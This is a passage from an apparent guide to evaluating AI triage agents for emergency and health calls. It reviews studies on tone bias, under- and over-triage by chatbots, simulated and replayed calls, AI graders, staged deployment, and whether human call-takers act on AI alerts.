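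Ng Ping Cheung and colleagues found that more distressed callers were more likely to be calling about someone who later died or needed intensive care. But only 25 of the 805 patients had such an outcome, while 62 callers were at level 3 or 4. Even if those callers had been calling about all 25 of these patients, 37 of the 62 alerts would have been for someone with a less serious outcome.

Callers' voices influence people too. Svensson (2014), in *Brief Emotional Vocal Expressions*, found that listeners used loudness to judge how much help callers needed. In *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance*, real dispatchers took simulated calls from actors whose voices had been altered by computer to sound more or less physically dominant. The alterations changed the dispatchers' decisions, and software could pick up this bias in training.

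Letting tone raise a call's priority but never lower it can still delay help for calm callers. Unless the service has an ambulance for everyone, moving a shouting caller up the queue moves a quiet one down. A service that wants to use tone should first show that using it identifies emergencies the words alone would miss, then measure how much longer calm callers with emergencies have to wait.

Crisis lines need particular care because they may most want help with the callers whose risk is hardest to judge. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* used voice features to separate high-risk from low-risk callers but left out everyone whose risk was ambiguous, so its results cannot show how the software would handle those callers.

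Some agents may respond to a caller's tone without being designed to, especially those that use a single model to process audio directly. The evaluator can test this by having one actor record the same words twice, once calmly and once in panic. If "he's collapsed and he won't wake up" gets an ambulance only in the panicked version, the agent has failed. It is also important to test the reverse, such as whether the agent treats a lost dog as an emergency because the caller is hysterical.

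### Conversation tests

The test callers should behave in ways that a polite volunteer would not.

| Caller's behaviour | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow an instruction | The caller cries "I can't" and lays the patient flat only at the fourth request | The agent repeats the instruction in the same few words, with a reason, and waits until it is done |
| Interrupts | Some interruptions are only "hurry up", while others add a fact such as "he's gone blue" | The agent uses any new fact, then returns to the unfinished instruction |
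| Plays down symptoms | The caller describes a heart attack but adds "it's probably nothing" | The disposition is the same as without the remark |
| Refuses to talk to a machine | The caller demands a person, or says nothing after the greeting | The agent transfers the call at the first demand, and treats silence as a possible emergency |
| Cannot speak freely | The caller whispers, or pretends to order food because an attacker is in the room | The agent switches to yes-or-no questions, says nothing that could expose the caller, and brings in a person |
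| Hangs up | The line goes dead after the caller has given an address | Staff get an alert at once, with the address and everything the caller said |

The agent should limit how often it repeats an instruction. If a caller weighs 50 kilos and her husband weighs 120, asking her for the tenth time to move him from the bed to the floor only wastes time. The test should include callers who refuse out of panic and callers who physically can't do what the agent asks. When a caller physically can't, the agent should look for another way, such as asking them to fetch a neighbour, or hand the call over to someone who can help.

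Interruptions are harder for software to handle than for people. An agent that stops talking whenever it hears a voice may stop at every sob and never finish saying "put your hands on the centre of his chest". An agent that ignores interruptions may talk over "he's started breathing again". The evaluator should play crying, barking and background shouting while the agent gives instructions, and count how many instructions it completes. In a second set of calls, the caller should interrupt with real news, and the evaluator should time how long the agent takes to react.

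Callers who play down symptoms may believe what they are saying. In *Correction*, an addition to their review of telephone triage, Schmidt Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2026) explain that callers interpret symptoms using their own knowledge and experience, which affects the words they choose. A man who thinks he has pulled a muscle will describe a pulled muscle. Each test case should therefore have one version in which the caller reports only sensations and another in which the caller also offers a harmless explanation for them.

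A caller who refuses to talk to a machine also needs a way to reach a human call-taker. An agent that answers only when every call-taker is busy, as in New Orleans, cannot transfer the caller immediately, so the caller should keep the place in the queue they would have had without the agent. Otherwise, people who distrust machines would wait longer for help with the same emergency.

The rules for the last two rows of the table can conflict. Ringing back is usually the right response to a dropped call, but a ringing phone could endanger someone hiding from an attacker. A person should therefore decide whether to ring back, using the recording and any earlier calls from that number. The evaluator should include a whispered call that ends abruptly and check that the agent does not ring back on its own.

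### Measuring abandonment and time to compressions

Abandonment is the share of callers who hang up before they get a disposition or reach a person. This rate depends on when counting starts. Suppose 1,000 people call a line answered by staff, and 80 hang up in the queue and another 10 after someone answers. On a line where a voice agent answers immediately, 60 of 1,000 callers hang up while talking to it.

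| Counting from | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The moment the phone is answered | 1.1% (10 of 920) | 6% (60 of 1,000) |
| The moment the call connects | 9% (90 of 1,000) | 6% (60 of 1,000) |

A service should publish both rates and show when in the call people hang up. If most hang up during a 20-second greeting, the maker can shorten it. If they hang up after the third question about an address, the speech recognition may be failing. The service should also report how many of those who hung up had an emergency, since ten abandoned calls about noise matter less than one from someone whose wife has collapsed.

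For cardiac arrest, the main measure should be the time from the connection of the call to the first chest compression. A median can mislead, because it covers only the callers who started. Suppose 100 volunteers follow each of two agents, with these results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who started compressions | 90 | 60 |
| Median time among those who started | 150 seconds | 120 seconds |
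| Volunteers who had started within three minutes | 70 | 55 |

Agent B has the better median only because the volunteers who struggled never started compressions, so the median leaves them out. A fairer measure is the share of all arrests presented in which the volunteer started compressions within a fixed time. This also counts the arrests that an agent failed to recognise, which the Danish figures omit. In a test with a training manikin, sensors can record exactly when the first compression happens and whether the volunteer is pressing hard and fast enough.

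### Actors, simulated callers and real ones

Real emotions may be subtler than acted ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) notes that people in clinics speak spontaneously, over background noise, and mostly in a neutral tone. Studies aimed at real calls do not always use recordings of them. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a review of the field, lists a 2009 study that gave call screening as one of its purposes but used EMO-DB, a collection of acted German speech.

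An actor or a language model with a synthetic voice is good enough for testing whether an agent repeats an instruction, because that depends mostly on what the caller does. The instructions for a simulated caller must specify the awkward behaviour, though, because a language model may otherwise answer every question helpfully and in order. The evaluator needs recordings of real callers to test whether the agent can understand a sobbing caller, or whether it stops talking each time she sobs, because both depend on the sound.

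Evaluators can also make recordings interactive. In the study of dominant voices, a hidden experimenter listened to each dispatcher's questions and chose the best reply from about 80 sentences recorded by actors. An evaluator could build a similar set from archived calls, if the law allows, by grouping short replies such as "yes", "I don't know" and "please hurry" from callers with similar voices. The replies won't always fit the question, but this also happens in real calls with frightened people.

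To check the actors, the service can play call-takers a mixture of real and acted clips without saying which is which, and ask them to rate the distress in each clip and guess whether it is real. If they identify nearly every acted clip, the evaluator should not rely on the acted clips to show how the agent handles distress. The mix of callers should also be realistic. Two thirds of the Danish callers were not noticeably stressed, so a test with only distressed callers would miss the errors the agent makes with calm ones.

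Actors cannot show how real callers will react to learning that they are talking to AI, and neither can volunteers, who have already agreed to talk to the agent. On a non-emergency line, a service could randomly assign calls to the agent or the usual queue during the same hours, then compare how many callers in each group hang up, ask for a person, give a full address or call 911 within the next hour. It could also randomly assign callers to one of two greetings, both saying plainly that they are talking to AI, to test whether the wording drives people away. Results from a non-emergency line would be weak evidence about emergencies, because a person willing to report a noisy party to an agent might not accept its instructions for chest compressions.

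## Moving from written cases to live calls

An evaluator can test a voice system on written cases without putting anyone at risk, but good results on these cases may not hold for a frightened caller on a poor line. A service should test in stages, and let the system affect real callers only after it has passed the earlier tests.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop progress |
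|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Whether the software judges urgency correctly from facts it is given | Whether it would have obtained or heard those facts | It under-triages a textbook emergency, or exceeds the agreed miss rate |
| Simulated calls | What it asks, and how it handles difficult callers | How real callers talk and behave | It leaves out a critical question or fails to hand over |
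| Replayed recordings | Whether it recognises emergencies in real speech | How callers would have answered its own questions | It misses emergencies that callers described clearly |
| Silent running | How it copes with the live mix of calls, busy hours and faults | How callers or staff would respond to it | It misses more than it did on recordings, fails to process calls, or would raise more alerts than staff could handle |
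| Supervised use | How real callers and staff respond | Rare harms, or what would happen without the supervisor | A supervisor has to rescue a caller from a dangerous error |
| Controlled trial | Whether callers fare better than with the usual service | How a later version, or another service, would perform | An interim check finds more harm than the agreed limit |

The service should set the limits before each stage begins. If the maker changes the software after a failure, the system should repeat the earlier stages too.

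### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The cases came from 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results.

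The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. For each one, the chatbot had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged in 65% of its responses for patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

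The 64 responses came from only four cases, two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one response, the chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the 128 responses under-triaged the patient.

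A reviewer objected in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) that 960 responses were not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affected the answers. The 52% is strong evidence that this version of the product mishandled one kind of asthma attack, but weak evidence about how often it misses emergencies in general.

Comments from relatives or friends, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", changed some answers. The effect was significant only in borderline cases, where either of two neighbouring urgency levels was acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, while the raw counts give about 4.5.

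Some of these comments raised a false alarm, although the paper's abstract describes the comments as minimising the symptoms. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. On a phone line, the caller is often the relative, so an evaluator should test reassurance and alarm separately.

Irrelevant facts had a larger effect in one case. ChatGPT Health showed a link to a suicide helpline in all 16 responses when a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal blood results.

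### How the answer format changes the result

The test made ChatGPT Health pick one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this format mattered. They gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The results for the same four emergencies depended heavily on the format:

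| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters. Every patient-style answer they scored as under-triage had advised same-day care, which the scale could record only as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers were also conditional. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. A nurse might give the same advice and then wait for the readings, but the test ended once the advice was given.

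This reply weakens the 52% as a general figure, but it does not clear ChatGPT Health, which was not available in the researchers' region. They note that ChatGPT Health made only one error on the four unvaried emergencies. That comparison makes the product look better than it was, because for asthma without test results it chose the emergency department in only one of the 16 variants, which happened to be the unvaried one. The six other models also did poorly on this case in every format, although a physician who reviewed some of the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice.

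OpenAI also said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company updates the model continuously, according to Pulse, a British news site for doctors.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on their answers to questions about breathing and lung problems. In the high-risk scenarios, 4 of 50 responses from ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged the problem, as did 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

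### Why another test found 5.5%

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar four-level scale and found far less under-triage. The chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%).

The choice of emergencies could explain much of the gap. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had added their four textbook emergencies to the main result, under-triage would have been 17% (33 of 192). If they had instead left out the asthma cases, it would have been 16% (5 of 32). The psychiatric test had 28 emergencies, so no single case could dominate the result.

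The two teams also wrote their cases differently. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose the level of urgency first, then had GPT-5.4 write a case with enough detail to justify it. A second model turned each case into a message, typically more than 550 words long, that contained every fact needed for the decision. Few callers would give such a complete account. In the ChatGPT Health emergencies, the chatbot had to work out how the illness was likely to progress in order to recognize the danger.

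The chatbots' caution also lowered the psychiatric figure. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and they over-triaged 80% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. A maker that quotes the 5.5% should also quote the over-triage figures.

Results depend on the product as well as on case design. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, was given the same cases as ChatGPT Health and under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies.

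The mix of cases can also inflate a model's overall accuracy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models were right 89% of the time, but half of its 50 cases needed an emergency department. The models more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Those two groups would make up a much larger share of medical calls on a non-emergency line, so accuracy would probably be lower there.

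An evaluator should publish the result for every case and let the system ask questions before it decides. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, as in a paired-case test, so that every system gets the same facts if it asks for them.

In the psychiatric study, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that transfers a call to staff only when the model rates its confidence as low would have caught none of those emergencies.

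### SAFE-Triage and consistent errors

Evaluators can also build written cases from the records of real patients. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* for SAFE-Triage, a framework that combines large automated tests with human review, AI grading and simulated cases. They used the framework to compare two text tools, GPT-5.2 with a set of instructions and a rule-augmented tool. The rule-augmented tool set the urgency with a statistical model and asked a structured series of yes-or-no questions, and a language model wrote most of the wording.

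The largest test covered 10,030 emergency department visits. It compared each tool's rating with the triage nurse's on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

| | Prompted GPT-5.2 | Rule-augmented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, as a share of all cases | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage, as a share of all cases | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated too low | 67.1% | 85.1% |
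| Average share of repeated runs giving the most common rating | 85% | 100% |

The last row comes from a separate test in which each tool assessed 40 cases 20 times. The rule-augmented tool gave each case the same rating all 20 times, but it was less safe. Consistent ratings make a fault easier to find and correct, but they can still be wrong.

The overall figures don't show the danger to the sickest patients. When GPT-5.2 under-triaged a level 1 patient, it almost always assigned level 2, which is still high-risk. The rule-augmented tool assigned 45% of level 1 patients to level 3 or a less urgent level. Both tools also did worse on acute neurological problems. GPT-5.2 under-triaged 26% of them, and the rule-augmented tool under-triaged 58%.

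These rates may overstate the tools' errors, because the nurses could see the patients and measure their vital signs, while the tools had neither advantage. But the rule-augmented tool may do worse on new patients, since the researchers tested it on the same visits they had used to build its statistical model. The results also provide little evidence about unnecessary emergency referrals, because every patient ended up in hospital and only 43 of the 10,030 were at level 4 or 5.

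The comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the extra under-triage, because the tools differed in several ways. The rule-augmented tool treated any symptom missing from the record as absent, which was probably a weakness. A voice agent would make the same mistake if it recorded "no" whenever a caller did not answer a question.

Results from larger collections of records can also mislead if they leave out unusable answers. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a Greek hospital. DeepSeek agreed most closely with the physicians' ratings, though only moderately. The analysis excluded answers in an unusable format, which made up 9.6% of DeepSeek's output, the highest share of any model. Evaluators should count such answers as failures, because they would be failures on a live call.

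### Using AI to grade the answers

Clinicians cannot read thousands of conversations, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade the conversations. In the SAFE-Triage study, GPT-5.2 and two critical care clinicians scored the same 40 cases on criteria such as diagnostic accuracy and whether the tool had asked enough questions.

The AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the clinicians' scores. The average correlation was about 0.19 for each tool, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. This may be partly because the clinicians gave GPT-5.2's answers close to full marks on many qualities, which left little variation to match. The AI grader was also stricter, giving GPT-5.2's answers an average of 4.5 out of 6, compared with the clinicians' 5.8.

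The grader did better when it had a clinician's model answer. For the rule-augmented tool, the grader's correlation with clinicians rose from 0.31 to 0.73 on whether the triage advice was appropriate, and from 0.44 to 0.63 on whether the tool had asked enough questions. The correlation stayed close to zero for the fluency and brevity of the text.

AI graders are more reliable when the question is narrow. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a language model to classify each free-text answer by how soon it told the patient to get help. Its labels matched the human coders' 82% of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with each other (83%).

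Simple text formulas were worse than AI graders at judging clarity. A standard readability formula gave the rule-augmented tool a better score, but clinicians found GPT-5.2's answers clearer. A service could use an AI grader to check what an agent advised and to flag suspicious calls, but clinicians should decide whether the advice was safe. They should also review a random sample of the calls the grader passed.

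### From text to voice

All of these tests used text. A person who types can take time to answer and read the advice twice, but a caller who hears "go to hospital if your glucose is above 250, or if your ketones are moderate, or if you can't check" has to remember three conditions while worrying about the patient. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers made urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. A voice agent should ask about one condition at a time, which makes it a different system from the one that passed the written test.

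A live call also limits how long a model can take to respond. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on transcripts of real triage conversations. In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of urgent patients (91%) but took an average of 17 seconds per case. The fastest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, took a third of a second and recognised 11%. After 17 seconds of silence, many callers would assume the line had gone dead. A maker might therefore use a faster model on the phone than in its written tests, so the evaluator should check that the phone system uses the same model version and settings as those tests.

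To measure how much worse a system performs by voice than in text, an evaluator can run each case twice, once with typed answers and once with an actor giving the same answers by phone. If the system recognises 95 of 100 emergencies in text and 88 by phone, it has missed at least seven by phone that it recognised in text. The evaluator should then check the transcripts, delays and interruptions in the calls that went wrong. Heerschap and colleagues call for tests of voice tools, partly because some patients cannot reliably use a text chat.

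### What simulated calls add

A simulated call lets the system choose its own questions. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to play both caller and dispatcher in 100 emergency conversations based on the records of 50 patients. The callers included patients, relatives, bystanders and people with limited English. At each turn, the software looked up the protocol for the likely complaint before the dispatcher replied.

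Four physicians who rated the conversations judged that the dispatcher had contacted the right additional services, such as police or poison control, in 94% of cases and had given advice in 91%. They rated the number of questions less favorably, as merely acceptable in 37% of cases.

The main benefit of such a system is control over the conditions of each call. Li and colleagues kept the patient's condition the same and changed only how the dispatcher asked questions. Asking one question at a time worked better than asking several together. In another experiment, they made callers resist the questions or give vague descriptions, and resistance caused the most trouble. A service could use this method to compare dozens of wordings overnight and then try the best few on people.

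Those 100 conversations leave out much of what makes real calls hard. They were in text, so there was no noise or mishearing. The simulated callers were mostly distressed. Every caller gave the same address, 123 Main Street, so the dispatcher never had to find someone on an unnamed road. The reported response times, such as 1.8 seconds in life-threatening cases, are estimates from the dialogue, not measurements of the software's speed.

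Simulated patients can also be too helpful. In the SAFE-Triage study, the simulated patient that answered GPT-5.2's questions expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of replies. A real caller may not know whether a neighbour is diabetic or when she was last well.

A simulation can also accidentally reveal the correct urgency level. Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, reported that adding conversations to patients' measurements reduced GPT-5.2's under-triage by 80%. But GPT-4.1 had written those conversations knowing the correct level. The researchers told it that the most urgent patients might not respond and that the least urgent would mainly want reassurance. They also told it not to reveal the level, but GPT-5.2 may still have inferred it from the style of the conversation. An evaluator can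 check for this by removing the symptoms from the dialogues. If the model still guesses the urgency better than chance, the dialogues contain clues that a real call would not.

### What replayed recordings leave out

Replaying recordings introduces real voices, accents and noise, but the recorded caller is answering the original call-taker's questions. Suppose the call-taker asked, "Is he breathing normally?" and the caller said, "No, he's sort of snoring." If the voice agent would have asked, "Is he breathing?", the caller might have said yes. On the replay, the agent benefits from the call-taker's better question. If the call-taker asked poor questions, the replay could make a good agent look worse.

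The evaluator can reduce this problem by pausing the recording before each of the call-taker's questions and logging what the agent would have asked. The recording is a fair test until the agent's question differs from the call-taker's in a way that could change the answer. After that, it tests only how the agent interprets someone else's interview. This matters less for software that prompts a call-taker, because a human would also choose the questions in live use, at least until the software's first prompt.

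The rest of the recording can also reveal the call-taker's decision. Once the call-taker says "I'm going to tell you how to do chest compressions", recognising a cardiac arrest is easy. The evaluator should therefore score the decision the system had reached before that moment, and record how many seconds before or after the call-taker the system recognised the emergency.

Archives of recordings can leave out the most urgent patients. Lee and colleagues used 1,057 conversations between nurses and patients in three South Korean emergency departments, but excluded the two most urgent levels because asking those patients for consent would have delayed their care. The models had to separate urgent patients from less urgent ones, so even the 91% figure doesn't measure how well they recognise someone whose life is in immediate danger. An emergency service needs legal permission to use recordings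 of its sickest callers, many of whom could not have consented during the call.

### Silent running

In silent running, the system processes live calls but nobody sees or acts on its output. This tests conditions that an archive cannot, such as a storm that triples the number of calls or a failed connection to the language model. It also gives the service realistic counts of false alarms. A 2% false alarm rate would mean about 40 false alerts a day at a centre that takes 2,000 calls a day, almost none of them for the condition in question.

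When a voice agent designed to talk to callers runs silently, it can listen and log when it would have transferred the call, but, as with recordings, it cannot ask questions. The service can therefore learn whether the agent recognises emergencies in a human call-taker's conversations, but not whether callers would talk to it.

The service also has to decide in advance what to do if the software detects an emergency that the call-taker has missed. Showing the alert would end the silent test for that call and might distract the call-taker with a false alarm, but ignoring it could leave a patient without help. One compromise is for a clinician who is not handling calls to review serious disagreements within minutes and intervene if the recording supports the software. The service should then report these calls separately. It should also stop silent running once it has enough emergencies for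 a reliable result, because patients can't benefit from a useful system while its output is hidden.

### The AMIE clinic study and supervised use

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, with 100 adult patients of a Boston clinic. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and would stop it for any of four reasons: a risk that someone would harm themselves or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient.

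The physicians did not stop any of the conversations. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. But the study could not test whether AMIE sends emergencies to hospital, because clinic staff had already judged that none of these patients needed emergency care. A chatbot that never referred anyone to an emergency department could have had the same safety record. The study also left out mental health problems, known pregnancies and people who could take part only by mobile phone.

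AMIE's supervisors spoke to each patient after the chat and could correct mistakes then. On an emergency call, that would be too late. A supervisor needs to hear both sides of the call and be able to take over with one button. The service should record how long each takeover takes and count both the calls supervisors interrupt and the errors they notice but let pass.

A service that wants to test emergency referral needs emergencies in the sample. It can start supervised use on a line that receives a few emergencies and add standardised callers who simulate more, without telling the supervisors which calls are tests. The test callers must not cause the service to send a real ambulance. If the agent fails to transfer a caller with crushing chest pain, the service should stop the test, even if the supervisor stepped in and the caller came to no harm.

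### The controlled trial

A supervised study without a comparison group cannot show whether callers would have done just as well with the usual service. A controlled trial randomly selects which calls, shifts or centres use the system. Researchers in Copenhagen tested cardiac arrest alerts by randomising individual calls.

The best unit to randomise depends on the system's role. If the system prompts call-takers, randomising calls is efficient, but staff may learn from the prompts and ask better questions in calls without them too. If the system answers calls itself, randomising calls could hide one of its main benefits, because every call it handles shortens the queue for everyone, including callers in the comparison group. Randomising whole shifts would capture that effect, though the trial would need more calls.

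The researchers should follow both groups the same way, using ambulance, hospital and death records, and include callers who hung up. Deaths from missed emergencies are usually too rare to compare, so most trials will need to measure missed emergencies and the time to the right response. An independent committee should check the results during the trial and be able to stop it.

The maker should not change the software during the trial except to fix a safety fault. Otherwise, the result could be an average of several versions, some of which no longer exist.

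### Which reporting guidelines apply

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should contain so that readers can judge a study. They apply to different stages:

| Type of study | Guideline | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Language model tested on written cases or transcripts | TRIPOD-LLM | Model version, dates, prompts and how people or software scored the answers |
| Accuracy against a reference standard | STARD, with its AI version STARD-AI | Who was included, how the researchers decided the right answer, and the full counts |
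| Early clinical use | DECIDE-AI | How people used the system, what errors occurred and what changed during the study |
| Controlled trial | CONSORT-AI for results, SPIRIT-AI for the plan | Software version, handling of poor inputs, the role of staff and an analysis of errors |

A study may need more than one reporting guideline. If a service runs a language model silently on live calls and compares the model's decisions with hospital diagnoses, both TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI are relevant.

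Following a reporting guideline can make a study's gaps visible, though it doesn't guarantee a good study or a safe system. Weilnhammer and colleagues published their completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist, in which they report that they did not evaluate how the chatbots should handle poor or missing information. Ramaswamy and colleagues cited the same guideline and released their cases, prompts and responses, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to rerun the cases and show how much the format mattered. A service buying a voice agent should ask for the same materials, along with recordings where the law allows, so that someone other than the maker can repeat the test.

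## Testing whether human oversight catches errors

Safety cases for voice AI often count a person as a safeguard, such as a call-taker who can overrule the software or a supervisor who can take over the call. A service has to test this safeguard like any other, because people can ignore good advice and accept bad advice. The best evidence from emergency calls comes from Copenhagen, where call-takers recognised cardiac arrests about equally well with and without an AI alert.

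### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listened to emergency calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. Only calls whose probability passed a threshold entered the comparison, and the system randomly assigned each one to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the call-taker's main screen. In the other, the system recorded the alert but did not show it.

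Call-takers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The system randomised 5,242 flagged calls. The researchers then removed the false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had started CPR before dialling, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
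| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Call-taker started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = 0.15 for recognition). The counts are compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Alerts appeared about 20 seconds before the call-takers recognised the arrest, but call-takers who saw them were no faster than those who did not.

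Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the software itself had higher sensitivity than the call-takers (85.0% against 77.5%) but lower specificity (97.4% against 99.6%). If call-takers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests in the two groups combined. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

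The 85.0% excludes about a quarter of the centre's 226,130 calls, which the software didn't process because the servers were too small for the load and the software was often down. The downtime affected arrests and other calls equally, so the software flagged about 64% of all the arrests reported to the centre (85.0% of 74.7%). An evaluation should count any emergency the software didn't process as a missed one.

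### Why most of the alerts were false

About 0.66% of the processed calls concerned a cardiac arrest. With that prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity above, 100,000 calls would produce these results:

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 561 | 2,583 | 3,144 |
| No alert | 99 | 96,757 | 96,856 |
| All calls | 660 | 99,340 | 100,000 |

Only 561 of the 3,144 alerts (18%) are true. A call-taker who sees four or five false alerts for every true one may reasonably learn to trust her own judgement instead.

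Alerts that contradicted the call-taker were probably right even less often. In the trial, 1,519 false alerts concerned patients who had not been sent a full cardiac arrest response, and 54 true alerts concerned arrests that the call-taker never recognised. If those two groups represent the alerts that contradicted the call-taker, only about 3% of such alerts were right. Most of the other true alerts concerned arrests that call-takers recognised on their own.

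If specificity rose to 99.5% and sensitivity stayed the same, 53% of alerts would be true. However, raising specificity simply by raising the alert threshold would lower sensitivity somewhat.

The trial did not establish why the alerts had so little effect, and Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no study has investigated the reasons. Hildt suggests poor training, lack of trust, the lack of any explanation for the alerts and the number of false alerts as possible causes. Blomberg and colleagues wished they had trained the call-takers more. The total number of alerts seems an unlikely cause, since there were only about five a day across the whole centre. Call-takers may instead have had too little experience with the alerts to know when to believe them.

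The researchers planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, but call-takers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit in flagged calls, but weak evidence that the alerts had no effect. Call-takers may also have learned from the alerts and improved in the calls without them, which would have reduced the measured difference.

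The trial also could not show whether call-takers became less careful when no alert appeared. The software missed about 167 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, and the comparison included none of them. To study that risk, researchers would have to randomise whole shifts or call-takers and include the calls the software did not flag.

### Later trials and stroke software

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch published by August 2026. In that trial, the AI's advice did change decisions.

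Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions in two Swedish regions when several low-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. Software scored each patient's risk from the answers and notes that nurses entered during the call. On about half of these occasions, chosen at random, the dispatcher assigning ambulances could see which patient had the highest score.

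Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient, as judged by vital signs, 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% of the time without it. Choosing at random would have done so 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers chose the patient the software recommended 80.9% of the time when they could see its advice and 54.0% when they could not.

Several differences from Copenhagen might explain why these dispatchers followed the advice. They asked for it by pressing a button when they were about to make the decision. Following it also didn't require them to send an extra ambulance.

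The dispatchers' corrections did not help overall. If they had always followed the software, the sickest patient would have gone first 72.2% of the time. The software was right more often when the screen showed high confidence (78.5%) than when it showed low confidence (67.4%). But dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%), so they apparently did not use the confidence level to decide when to overrule it.

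This evidence is fragile. The result was only just significant (P = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that filling in missing data with different random numbers could change whether it is significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 cases. Lee, Kim and Chang judged the trial to be at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial to raise some concerns.

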